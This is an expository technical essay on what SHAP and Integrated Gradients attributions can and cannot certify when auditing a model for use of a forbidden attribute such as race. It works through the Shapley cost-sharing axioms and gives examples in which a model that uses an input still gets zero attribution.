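# What feature attribution can and cannot certify about a model's use of forbidden information

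## What does it mean for a model not to use a piece of information?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output. Here, a model is a function that takes a list of inputs, such as an applicant's income, age and district, and returns a score, such as an estimated chance that the applicant will repay a loan. An attribution method gives each input a number, called its attribution, which is meant to measure that input's share of the score. The best-known methods are SHAP, which takes its formula from a game-theoretic rule for dividing a joint gain, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes between a reference case and the case being explained.

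SHAP began as a way to explain single predictions. Practitioners now also average each input's absolute SHAP values over many cases and discard the inputs with small averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) examines this practice. Auditors, who check whether a model follows a rule or a promise, are tempted to do the same. Often the rule forbids the model from using certain information, such as an applicant's race, which is then called the forbidden attribute. If its attribution is close to zero, the model seems to have followed the rule.

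Some audits rely on attributions from the start. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a patient will leave hospital the next day and computes a SHAP attribution for each word or word fragment in the input. The audit flags words that both rank near the top and appear on a list of discharge terms ("home", "tomorrow"), masks them, and retrains the model, so words with low attributions are not examined.

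An audit can find no use of the forbidden attribute in a model that does use it (a false clearance), or find use in a model that does not (a false accusation). Sampling noise causes some errors of both kinds. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, reports that standard fairness metrics raise false alarms in small groups, while fixed thresholds miss real disparities in large groups. Better statistics can reduce those errors, but they don't help an auditor who measures one kind of use and certifies the absence of another. That mistake is easy to make because "the model does not use race" has several meanings, and a model can satisfy one while violating another.

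### Functional, statistical, predictive and causal non-use

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts these meanings by stating a null hypothesis for each notion of relevance, which gives the exact condition under which an input is irrelevant.

Functional non-use is a property of the model as a formula, whoever the applicants are. In the global sense, a model does not use an input if changing that input while holding all the others fixed never changes the score. Equivalently, some function g of the other inputs alone gives the same score as the model f on every possible case. The size of a violation is the largest change in score that changing that input alone can produce.

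Non-use can also hold only locally, near one case. A lender's model might use age only for incomes below 20,000, in which case it makes no local use of age for an applicant who earns 50,000. Non-use at a point is weaker still and requires only that the slope of the score in that input be zero there. If a score depends on (age − 40)², its slope in age is zero for a forty-year-old, even though the model depends on age. Global non-use implies local non-use, which implies a zero slope, but neither converse holds. A yes/no flag has no slopes or neighbourhoods, so local non-use of a flag means that flipping it for one person leaves the score unchanged. Below, "functional non-use" means global non-use unless qualified.

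Statistical non-use concerns a population. In the marginal version, knowing a person's group does not help predict that person's score. In the conditional version, it does not help someone who already knows all the person's other inputs.

Predictive non-use (Raskutti and colleagues call it risk-based) compares the lowest error that any model of a given type can reach with the input and without it. If the two errors are equal, the input is null. This is a fact about the data, the type of model and the measure of error, not about any particular fitted model. A developer who shows that dropping race does not reduce accuracy has shown that a model could do without race, but the deployed model may still use it.

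Suppose someone could intervene in the world to change people's group membership and let everything that depends on it change too, such as where they live or what they earn. Causal non-use means that the distribution of scores would stay the same, in which case the forbidden attribute is causally null.

### Which fairness criterion goes with which meaning

Raskutti and colleagues match these ideas to the fairness literature's own terms, some exactly and others loosely.

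Marginal statistical non-use is the same as demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of scores, or the same acceptance rate, in every group. Parity doesn't restrict how the model produces those results. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) imagine a bank whose software gives loans to a random 30% of one group and to the 30% of the other group with the most savings. The acceptance rates are equal, but the software treats applicants differently by group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) similarly criticizes parity, with examples in which it holds but the outcome is blatantly unfair to individuals.

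The listed match for conditional non-use is equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equalized odds requires the prediction to be independent of the group among people with the same true outcome, such as those who repaid. This is a conditional independence, but it holds the outcome fixed, whereas conditional non-use holds the other inputs fixed. A closer match is the comparison of conditional acceptance rates that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe in *Classification*, a chapter of their fairness textbook. It requires equal acceptance rates among people who share a chosen characteristic, such as education. They warn that the result depends heavily on which characteristic is chosen. An employer who wants to exclude a group can demand needless qualifications that the group less often has, and will then look innocent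 in any comparison among equally educated applicants.

*Fairness Through Awareness* proposes individual fairness, which requires a model to treat people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. Raskutti and colleagues classify it as local functional non-use. This classification holds only if the similarity measure counts two people who differ just in the forbidden attribute as alike. Individual fairness also limits how differently a model may treat people who differ slightly in permitted ways.

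Their table has no entry for global functional non-use, but fairness through unawareness is an obvious candidate. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a process that does not explicitly use the protected attribute. Galhotra and colleagues turn much the same idea into a software test that changes only the applicant's race, runs the program again, and counts how often the output changes. They call what they find "causal discrimination", which can be confusing because the test changes the program's input and nothing in the applicant's life. In the terms used here, it is a test of functional use.

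Predictive non-use has no entry either. The closest concept is what Barocas and colleagues call sufficiency, which means that once the score is known, group membership does not help predict the outcome.

Causal non-use corresponds to counterfactual fairness, except that Kusner and colleagues define counterfactual fairness for each person, while Raskutti and colleagues compare whole distributions, which is less strict. For example, suppose a model reads the group flag and a coin toss recorded for each person, and returns 1 when the two differ. Intervening on group membership doesn't change the distribution of scores, because half the population still scores 1, but changing any person's group would reverse that person's score.

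A model can meet the functional standard of non-use while failing the causal one, and the reverse. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer predicts accidents from whether a driver has a red car. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one group also like red cars, but drive no worse than anyone else. A price based on colour alone doesn't take group as an input, but still charges that group more. Let the taste for red be X = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is the group flag. Then X − A equals U, so a price based on X − A is counterfactually fair even though its formula includes the forbidden flag. An auditor who insisted on deleting A would make the pricing worse by the causal standard.

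### Three models with the same scores

An example with a very small population shows how much the meanings of "not using" information can differ. It is adapted from a pair of examples in Raskutti and colleagues in which one input is an exact copy of another. Everyone has a forbidden group flag A and lives in a district Z, each either 0 or 1. A = Z for everyone, and half the people are in each group. Three lenders score these people using A, Z, and the average (A + Z)/2, respectively.

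| Group A | District Z | Share of people | Model A | Model Z | Model (A + Z)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | one half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | one half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | nobody | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | nobody | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The three lenders agree on every real person's score. Their formulas give different scores only in the two rows without people. The verdicts on whether each model uses A are as follows.

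| Meaning of non-use | Nearest fairness criterion | Model A | Model Z | Model (A + Z)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Fairness through unawareness | use | non-use | use |
| Marginal statistical | Demographic parity | use | use | use |
| Conditional statistical, given the district | Conditional acceptance rates | non-use | non-use | non-use |
| Predictive | Sufficiency | non-use | non-use | non-use |
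| Causal | Counterfactual fairness | use | depends on why A = Z | use |

The marginal row is as bad as it can be: one group always scores 1 and the other always 0, so the score reveals the group completely. The conditional row is clean for a slightly silly reason. Anyone who knows the district already knows the group, and there is nothing left to learn from it. Predictive non-use holds because whatever a model can do with A it can do equally well with Z. Sufficiency holds too, since the score is itself a copy of the flag and the flag can add nothing to it. So a lender who scores people by their forbidden group and by nothing else passes two of the five tests. (Equalized odds fails for all three models, unless everyone in one group repays and nobody in the other does.)

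Whether group membership causally affects model Z's score depends on facts outside the table. If group membership determines where people can live, as under segregated housing, then changing a person's group would change their district and therefore their score. If a third factor causes both group and district, changing the group alone would not change the district. The records of who lives where are the same in either case.

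Only model Z is free of functional use, yet it still separates the groups perfectly. *KAISEN* (2026) finds a milder form of this pattern in clinical risk models. It audits three types of model, none of which takes any of 15 sensitive attributes as an input. Disparities between groups still arise through proxies, which are permitted inputs that correlate with group membership. District Z is an extreme example of a proxy.

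*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2020) confuses the rows of that second table. It first defines demographic parity correctly, as independence of the score from the protected attribute, but then offers a negligible SHAP value for that attribute as an equivalent definition. Model Z is a counterexample because it never reads A, so A gets a SHAP value of zero under the common version of the method, yet the scores violate parity as much as possible. The paper's case study used data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Without access to the tool itself, the researchers trained a stand-in model and found a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05 for race, against 0.01 for a randomly shuffled race column. That is some evidence that the stand-in reads race. To test parity, they needed only to compare its scores across racial groups. If the scores had differed while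 the SHAP value for race was near zero, their method would have wrongly classified the model as satisfying parity.

The three models may also help explain why repeated audits disagree. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), when inputs are strongly correlated, two auditors who examine the same architecture trained on the same data from different random seeds may reach opposite conclusions about reliance on a protected attribute. A postcode might rank third in importance in one training run and eighth in the next. The paper treats this as unreliability in the audit, comparable to a coin flip. In the population above, however, both auditors may be right about the model they each examined, because nothing in the training data favours A over Z, and one run may produce a formula close to A while another produces one close to Z. The proposed remedy, averaging attributions over many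 retrained models, describes the training procedure rather than the single model a bank uses on its customers.

### Inputs that nobody has

Models A and Z differ only in how they treat a member of group 0 in district 1 and a member of group 1 in district 0, and no such people exist. A claim of functional non-use is therefore partly a claim about imaginary applicants. An auditor cannot establish it from the record of past decisions alone, even if that record is complete. Someone has to read the formula or run the model on made-up cases. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) considers an outside auditor who can only submit inputs and record the predictions, and even that auditor can run made-up cases.

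Bhattacharjee and colleagues build this point into their definition by always specifying a set of cases. An input can be discarded over that set if any two cases in it that agree on all other inputs get the same output. Over the two kinds of real people, A can be discarded from all three models, because no two people share a district and differ in group, so the condition holds trivially. Over all four rows, A can be discarded only from model Z. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these four rows the extended support, meaning every combination of values that occur individually in the data, whether or not they occur together.

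For a promise about how a model will treat future applicants, an extended support seems a better default for an audit than the set of real-world inputs. Galhotra and colleagues point out that testing only real-world inputs can hide discrimination. Populations also change. Once a member of group 0 moves to district 1, model A refuses that person a loan (output 0) and model Z grants it (output 1). There is still a respectable case for using only real inputs. A bank may care only about applicants who resemble its customers, as Galhotra and colleagues grant, and a model's answer to an impossible application harms nobody. Some combinations in an extended support are absurd, such as a five-year-old with thirty years of work experience, and a model's behaviour there may be an accident of fitting. It therefore seems best to remove the plainly impossible cases by hand and state the choice of set in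 the audit.

The disagreement matters less when the inputs are less closely related. If every combination of group and district occurs among real people, even rarely, then conditional statistical non-use and functional non-use coincide on these inputs for a model with no randomness in its output. Raskutti and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous inputs, with the key condition that no input is fully determined by the others. Even if only one applicant in ten thousand is mismatched, the two notions agree in principle, but an auditor would need a great many records to detect any use of the forbidden information.

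### Forbidden columns and forbidden concepts

All of this assumes that the forbidden attribute is a column in the model's input, with a value that an auditor can flip. Often there is no such column. Barocas and colleagues note that software can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with very high accuracy. They also imagine a start-up that predicts income from a genome. DNA carries information about ancestry, which in some countries correlates with income, so the start-up's model would probably use ancestry without having it as an input. Deleting a few genetic markers would not stop the model from doing this. In cases like these the forbidden attribute is a concept, meaning a property that is not an input column but that a person or model can infer from the inputs.

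The statistical meanings extend easily to concepts if each person has a label. An auditor can compare scores for men's and women's retinas just as they would for two values of a flag. Functional non-use does not extend this way, because nobody can change the sex in a photograph while holding all other inputs fixed. The inputs are pixels, and if they all stay fixed, so does the picture. Requiring non-use of every pixel that carries some information about sex could leave the model with almost no input. To define functional non-use of sex, an auditor has to specify which picture would show the same eye in a person of the other sex. That requires a theory of how sex affects retinas, which the model's formula does not provide.

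## What do the axioms behind Shapley values and Integrated Gradients guarantee?

An auditor who finds that race has an attribution of zero would like to conclude that the model does not use race. Developers usually defend attribution methods with axioms, which are conditions that a method provably satisfies, and with uniqueness theorems, which show that no other method satisfies the same conditions. Economists wrote most of these axioms for a different problem, which was how to divide the cost of a service among the people who share it.

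### Dividing a shared bill

Suppose a clinic and a school both need a data line. A line for the clinic alone costs 60, a line for the school alone costs 40, and one line that serves both costs 80. The clinic adds 60 to the cost if it signs up first and 40 if it signs up after the school, so it pays the average, 50. The school adds 40 if it signs up first and 20 if it signs up after the clinic, so it pays 30. Each user's payment is its Shapley value, the average of what it adds to the cost over all orders in which the users can join.

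For n users, let v(S) be the cost of serving only the group S, with v = 0 for the empty group. User i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of users in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the cost of serving S. The first is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

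The mathematician Lloyd Shapley derived this rule from axioms in 1953. Later authors usually list four. The dummy axiom requires that a user who never adds to the cost, such as a library that the line passes anyway, pay nothing. Completeness, which economists call efficiency or budget balance, requires the shares to add up to the whole bill. Symmetry requires that two users who always add the same amount pay the same. Linearity requires that when a bill has several parts, such as installation and maintenance, each user's share of the total equal the sum of that user's shares of the parts. Shapley's own list was shorter. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, one of his axioms required that if only the members of some group T affect the cost, those members together pay all of it. This implies both completeness and the dummy axiom.

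Only one division satisfies all four axioms for every possible v. The theorem assumes that v is known, which is reasonable for a data line because someone can ask the telephone company what each group would cost.

### When users want different amounts

In the example, each user either has the line or doesn't, but real users also demand different quantities, such as minutes of calls. The cost is then a function C(x₁, …, xₙ) of everyone's demands. Economists assume that it is zero when nobody demands anything and never falls when someone demands more. Two extensions of the Shapley value cover this case.

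The Shapley–Shubik method switches each user's demand from zero to its full amount in one step. It defines the cost of serving a group as C evaluated with the group's demands at their full amounts and all others at zero, then applies the Shapley formula to these costs to calculate each user's share.

The Aumann–Shapley method raises all demands in proportion from zero to their full amounts. It charges each user for the cost increase due to that user's demand, so user i pays xᵢ times the average slope of C in xᵢ along this path. The idea comes from *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968), which extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. In a billing problem, each tiny unit of demand corresponds to one such player. According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), Billera, Heath and Raanan first applied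 the theory in 1978, to set equitable telephone rates. Axioms stated in purely economic terms followed in 1982.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares the two methods on the cube of a sum, C = (x₁ + x₂)³. With demands of x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, the bill is 6³ = 216.

Under Shapley–Shubik, user 1 adds 5³ = 125 if it comes first and 216 − 1 = 215 if it comes second, for an average of 170. User 2 adds 1 if it comes first and 216 − 125 = 91 if it comes second, for an average of 46.

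Under Aumann–Shapley, the demands after a fraction t of the route are 5t and t. C has the same slope for both users, 3(6t)² = 108t², which averages 36 over t from 0 to 1. User 1 therefore pays 5 × 36 = 180 and user 2 pays 36.

The methods differ because Shapley–Shubik adds each user's whole demand in one step. If we cut each demand into m equal slices and treat each slice as a separate player, user 2's total share is 36 + 10/m. This equals the Shapley–Shubik share of 46 when m = 1, falls to 41 when m = 2 and 37 when m = 10, and approaches the Aumann–Shapley share of 36 as m grows.

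Which division is better? Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, which appeared in a journal in 1999, show that the answer depends on one choice between axioms. They consider methods that are additive (a weak form of linearity) and satisfy the dummy axiom. They also consider scale invariance, under which the choice of units, such as minutes or hours, does not affect anyone's bill. Two further axioms then lead in different directions:

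- Demand monotonicity requires that a user who demands more never pay less for it. Together with scale invariance, it leaves only methods that average over joining orders, possibly with unequal weights. If users' names must not matter either, only Shapley–Shubik remains, apart from a technical continuity condition.
- Proportionality, which Friedman and Moulin call average cost pricing for homogeneous goods, applies when the cost depends only on total demand. Everyone must then pay the same price per unit. Together with scale invariance, it leaves only Aumann–Shapley.

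No additive method that satisfies the dummy axiom can have both properties. In the cube example, Aumann–Shapley charges both users 36 per unit, while Shapley–Shubik charges the large user 34 per unit and the small user 46, which violates proportionality.

The minimum of two demands shows the opposite failure. Suppose the cost is min(x₁, x₂), as when a factory pays by the pair to box left and right shoes. For demands of 5 and 1, only the second demand limits the number of pairs anywhere on the Aumann–Shapley route, so user 2 pays the whole bill of 1. With x₁ still at 5, raising x₂ to 4 raises user 2's bill to 4. But raising x₂ further, to 6, cuts user 2's bill to zero, because the first demand is now the smaller one and user 1 pays everything. User 2 has saved money by ordering more. Shapley–Shubik splits the bill equally in each case, which gives 0.5 and 0.5 at demands of 5 and 1. (Sundararajan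 and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for that case, which is a slip. Neither user can lower the cost by joining, so neither share can be negative.)

Economists had practical reasons for their preferences. Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, considers a firm whose products share facilities. If a manager lowers a product's marginal cost at every level of output, the accounts should reward the manager by showing a lower unit cost for that product. Young proves that Aumann–Shapley is the only symmetric cost-allocation method that guarantees this.

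### From a bill to a model's score

Explaining a model can be treated as a cost-sharing problem in which the inputs are the users, their values are the demands and the score is the cost. Cost sharing starts from zero demand, whereas attribution starts from a baseline x′, a reference case to which the method compares the case x. It then divides the difference in score, f(x) − f(x′), among the inputs.

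In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) made this generalization for known formulas before anyone used it for neural networks. In their example, a manufacturer's spending on a foreign part is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. A simple way to divide the rise of 86 is to multiply each change by the slope at the end point. This gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5, far more than 86, because the slopes are much steeper at the end than at the start. Multiplying each change by its average slope along the straight line from start to end gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

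Sundararajan, Taly and Yan brought this calculation to neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), under the name Integrated Gradients. The attribution of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Integrated Gradients is the Aumann–Shapley method when the baseline is zero and f is a cost function. It requires a differentiable model, so it does not work on an ensemble of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

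Shapley–Shubik also has a counterpart, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. It defines v(S) as the score when the inputs in S have the case's values and all others have the baseline's, then applies the Shapley formula, so it doesn't need slopes.

Sundararajan and Najmi try to reduce every attribution problem to cost sharing so that the economists' uniqueness theorems will apply. This is difficult because a model's baseline need not be zero and its score can fall when an input rises. To handle a nonzero baseline, they shift each input so that its baseline value becomes zero, and reverse its sign if its value in the case being explained is below the baseline. These changes don't affect the attributions if the method satisfies affine scale invariance, which requires that an input's attribution not depend on its unit or zero point, so that a temperature gets the same attribution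 in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

To remove the second, they write the model as the difference of two functions that never decrease when an input increases. Take a credit score f = x₁ − 3x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt. It equals 4x₁ minus (3x₁ + 3x₂), and both can serve as cost functions. The first function attributes 4x₁ to income and nothing to debt. The second attributes 3x₁ to income and 3x₂ to debt. By linearity, the attributions for f are the differences, x₁ for income and −3x₂ for debt, which match the terms of f.

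The table lists the axioms in the form they take for models.

| Axiom | Requirement | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | An input that the model never uses gets zero | yes | yes |
| Completeness | Attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′) | yes | yes |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' attributions | yes | yes |
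| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values, in the case and in the baseline, get equal attributions | yes | yes |
| Affine scale invariance | An input's unit and zero point do not matter | yes | yes |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If moving inputs from the baseline towards the case never lowers the score, no attribution is negative | yes | yes |
| Demand monotonicity | If the score never falls as an input rises, raising that input never lowers its attribution | yes | no |
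| Proportionality | If the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the inputs' values | no | yes |

Non-decreasing positivity was added later to repair a gap in the reduction. The economists' cost-sharing theorems assume that shares are never negative, but attributions must sometimes be negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that an attribution method can be linear and scale-invariant and still give negative shares when applied to a cost function. The theorems do not cover such a method, so the reduction fails as stated.

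The same gap invalidated an earlier claim. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, represents additive cost-sharing methods as sums of path methods, which add up slopes along a path from zero demand to full demand. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* cited this result to claim that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance (the requirement that attributions depend only on the model's outputs, not on its code). But Friedman's paths never turn back, whereas the four axioms allow paths that do. Suppose f = x₁x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 1). The path goes once around the unit square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to the baseline, and then through (1, 0) to the case. Adding up the slopes attributes −1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. These sum to 1, as completeness requires, and the method satisfies the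 dummy axiom, but x₁ gets a negative attribution although raising it never lowers the score.

Non-decreasing positivity excludes such routes. Using this axiom, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove a version of the uniqueness claim in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. They show that, for a broad class of neural networks, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.

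The mathematics is now sound, but proportionality is hard to justify for a model. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate it with investors who pool their dollars and divide the return. Dollars are interchangeable, so equal contributions deserve equal payouts. They concede that the axiom looks more sensible for costs than for models. A credit model's inputs include age, income and district, and there is no obvious reason to treat a year of age and a thousand dollars of income as equal contributions. Demand monotonicity is easier to defend, since it would be odd for a higher income to get a smaller attribution in a model whose score always rises with income, but neither axiom has much to do with whether a model uses race.

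Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree if and only if the function is a sum of two parts: one that adds up separate functions of single inputs, and one that is multilinear, meaning it adds up products in which no input occurs more than once. The manufacturer's spending has this form, so Baseline Shapley divides the rise of 86 the same way Integrated Gradients does. The cube of a sum does not have this form, because it contains terms like x₁²x₂.

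A tool with "SHAP" in its name may also fail the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi cite Deep SHAP, a fast approximation that applies the Shapley formula to a neural network layer by layer. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂x₃, with all three inputs at 1 and the baseline at 0. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, Deep SHAP gives attributions of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, the attributions are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Baseline Shapley gives each input 1/3 in both cases.

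### Three ways to leave an input out

Shapley's theorem singles out one division once v is known, but a model does not come with a v. The model needs a value for every input, so it has no score for "income and age without race" until someone chooses what to substitute for race. There are three common choices.

The baseline version takes the values of the inputs outside S from one reference input x′, so v(S) = f(x_S, x′ outside S), where x_S denotes the case's values for the inputs in S.

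Interventional SHAP draws the missing values from background data, a set of reference inputs, regardless of the values of the present inputs. Then v(S) is the average of f(x_S, r outside S) over the background cases r. The resulting attributions are the average of the baseline attributions computed using each background case as the baseline.

Conditional SHAP draws the missing values only from cases that match x on the inputs in S, so v(S) is the average of f(r) over cases r with r_S = x_S.

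(In the last two versions, completeness refers to the average score over the data in place of the baseline's score.)

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show how much this choice can matter. A moving company scores applicants on two yes/no inputs, whether they are male and whether they are good at lifting. The model gives a 1 (hire) to men who are good lifters and a 0 to everyone else. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who are good lifters, 40% are men who are not good lifters, and 10% are women, none of whom are good lifters. The table gives the attributions for a man who is a good lifter. Those in the first row follow from the formula, and Merrick and Taly report the rest.

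| How absent inputs get their values | Male | Good lifter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: a woman who is not a good lifter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Interventional: the actual applicants | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Interventional: each input drawn separately from its own column | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| Interventional: all four combinations equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Conditional: the actual applicants | 0.028 | 0.472 | 0.5 |

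All five rows are exact Shapley values of the same model for the same man. The second row shows why they differ. Comparing him with a woman who is not a good lifter gives each input 0.5. Comparing him with a man who is not a good lifter gives lifting 1 and being male 0, because only lifting differs. Comparing him with another man who is a good lifter gives both inputs 0. Weighting these results by 10%, 40% and 50% gives 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. The forbidden attribute gets little because most applicants in the background data are men.

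In the conditional version, learning that an applicant is a good lifter reveals that he is a man, so the average score for matching cases rises to 1. Learning that he is a man raises that average only from 1/2 to 5/9, because many men in the data are not good lifters.

The model rejects every woman, and changing this applicant's sex would reverse the decision. Yet an auditor who dismissed attributions below 0.05 would clear the model under the conditional version, while one who used the baseline version would attribute half the score to sex. Both could cite Shapley's theorem. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of versions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason to prefer one of them. That seems somewhat too strong, since the theorem does determine how to divide a given v. All the disagreement in the table comes from the choice of v, which the theorem leaves open.

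The name "SHAP" does not identify the version either. Merrick and Taly note that the original definition of SHAP is conditional, while KernelSHAP, a popular algorithm for computing it, draws absent inputs in the interventional way. An audit that reports "the SHAP value of race" therefore needs to specify which version was used.

### A fair bill is not a test of use

*Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) calls the dummy axiom the "central equity postulate" of Shapley's theory. The axiom expresses the principle of no cross-subsidy, under which people don't pay for costs they are not responsible for. The paper treats this as one defensible principle among others. Post offices charge the same for rural and urban letters although rural delivery costs more, and many people find that fair as well. They charge more for international mail, in line with the no-subsidy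 principle. A society can choose between these rules, but whether a model uses race is a question of fact that doesn't depend on which rule is chosen.

Economists also knew the cost function C. They could see from it who added nothing to the cost, and the axiom then determined what to charge those people. An auditor instead starts from the charge and tries to learn something about the function.

The dummy axiom permits one such inference, from a nonzero attribution to functional use. It requires an attribution of zero for any input that the model does not functionally use, in the global sense that Raskutti and colleagues define. A nonzero attribution therefore proves that the model uses the input for some combination of values, though perhaps one that no real applicant has. Exact values of Baseline Shapley, interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients never falsely indicate functional use.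 The two Shapley methods keep this guarantee when they average over a random sample of joining orders, provided that each comparison fills in the same reference values before and after the input joins. If the model never reads the input, the difference is then always exactly zero. Conditional SHAP lacks this guarantee, and Merrick and Taly show that it can attribute 0.05 to lifting in a model that hires on sex alone.

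The size of an attribution is less informative than the fact that it is non-zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider f = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero and both inputs at 2. Baseline Shapley gives each input half of the score. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and x₂ a share of 1/101, which they find equitable because the formula multiplies by x₁ a hundred times and by x₂ once. That is a reasonable division of credit, but x₂ receives less than 1% even though setting it back to its baseline would reduce the whole score to zero.

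No axiom in the table guarantees that a model ignores an input with zero attribution. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients even satisfy a stricter dummy axiom, which Sun and Sundararajan state for path methods. It requires zero attribution for any input that has no effect anywhere in the box of values between the baseline and the case. In the earlier example, a lender's model uses age only for incomes below 20,000. If the baseline applicant earns 30,000 and the applicant in question earns 50,000, both methods must give age zero attribution, even though the model uses age for applicants below the 20,000 threshold.

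## Does a zero attribution show that the model ignores the input?

To certify that a model doesn't use an input, an auditor needs the converse of the dummy axiom, that the model never uses an input whose attribution is zero. The converse fails for Shapley attributions because each one is an average whose positive and negative terms can cancel, so an input the model uses can have zero attribution. Early advocates of Shapley attributions nevertheless came close to promising the converse. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, quote a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote that the axioms together ensure that an input's attribution reflects any effect it has on the output.

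### How effects cancel

Suppose a model computes XOR, returning 1 when exactly one of two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂, is 1, and 0 otherwise. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input being explained be (1, 1). If x₁ changes from 0 to 1 before x₂ does, it raises the output from 0 to 1, a contribution of +1. If x₁ changes after x₂, it lowers the output from 1 to 0, a contribution of −1. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these contributions, which is zero, and by symmetry x₂ also gets zero. Yet changing either input alone at (1, 1) flips the output.

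Integrated Gradients also gives an attribution of zero. For fractional inputs, XOR becomes x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, whose slope in x₁ is 1 − 2x₂. On the straight line from the baseline to the case, x₂ rises from 0 to 1, so the slope falls steadily from +1 to −1 and averages zero.

An input's effects can cancel even when the model's output differs from the baseline, unlike in the XOR example, where the two outputs are the same. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model that returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. The case is (1, 1), and all four combinations are equally common in the background data. If x₁ joins first, the average output rises from 3/4 to 1. If it joins second, the average falls from 5/4 to 1. These contributions, +1/4 and −1/4, cancel, so x₁ gets zero and x₂ gets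 the whole difference of 1/4 between this output and the average. An auditor would conclude that x₂ alone produced the result, but x₂ makes no difference while x₁ is 1, and changing x₁ alone moves the output to 3/2. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models with the same defect, so it doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

### A population in which every attribution is zero

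A zero for one person may be a coincidence, which is one reason auditors average over many people. Averaging does not help if the effects cancel for everyone. Suppose a lender's model gives the scores below for the population in which group A always equals district Z and half the people are in each group. The attributions are interventional SHAP values, with the real population as background data.

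| Group A | District Z | Share of people | Score | Attribution of A | Score if only A changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | one half | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | one half | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | nobody | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | nobody | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

The zeros arise because A's contributions cancel. For a person at (0, 0), A contributes nothing when the baseline is someone else at (0, 0). When the baseline is someone at (1, 1), A contributes 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3 if it joins first and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 if it joins second, which average to zero, as in XOR. The same happens for people at (1, 1). At the unoccupied point (1, 0), the contributions don't cancel. A contributes 0.3 relative to a person at (0, 0), who differs only in group, and nothing relative to a person at (1, 1), who differs only in district, so its average contribution is 0.15.

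The average absolute attribution of A over real people is therefore exactly zero, and a developer who follows common practice would discard A as unused. But changing any real person's flag would change their score by 0.3. For example, everyone in group 1 scores 0.6 and would score 0.9 if flagged as group 0.

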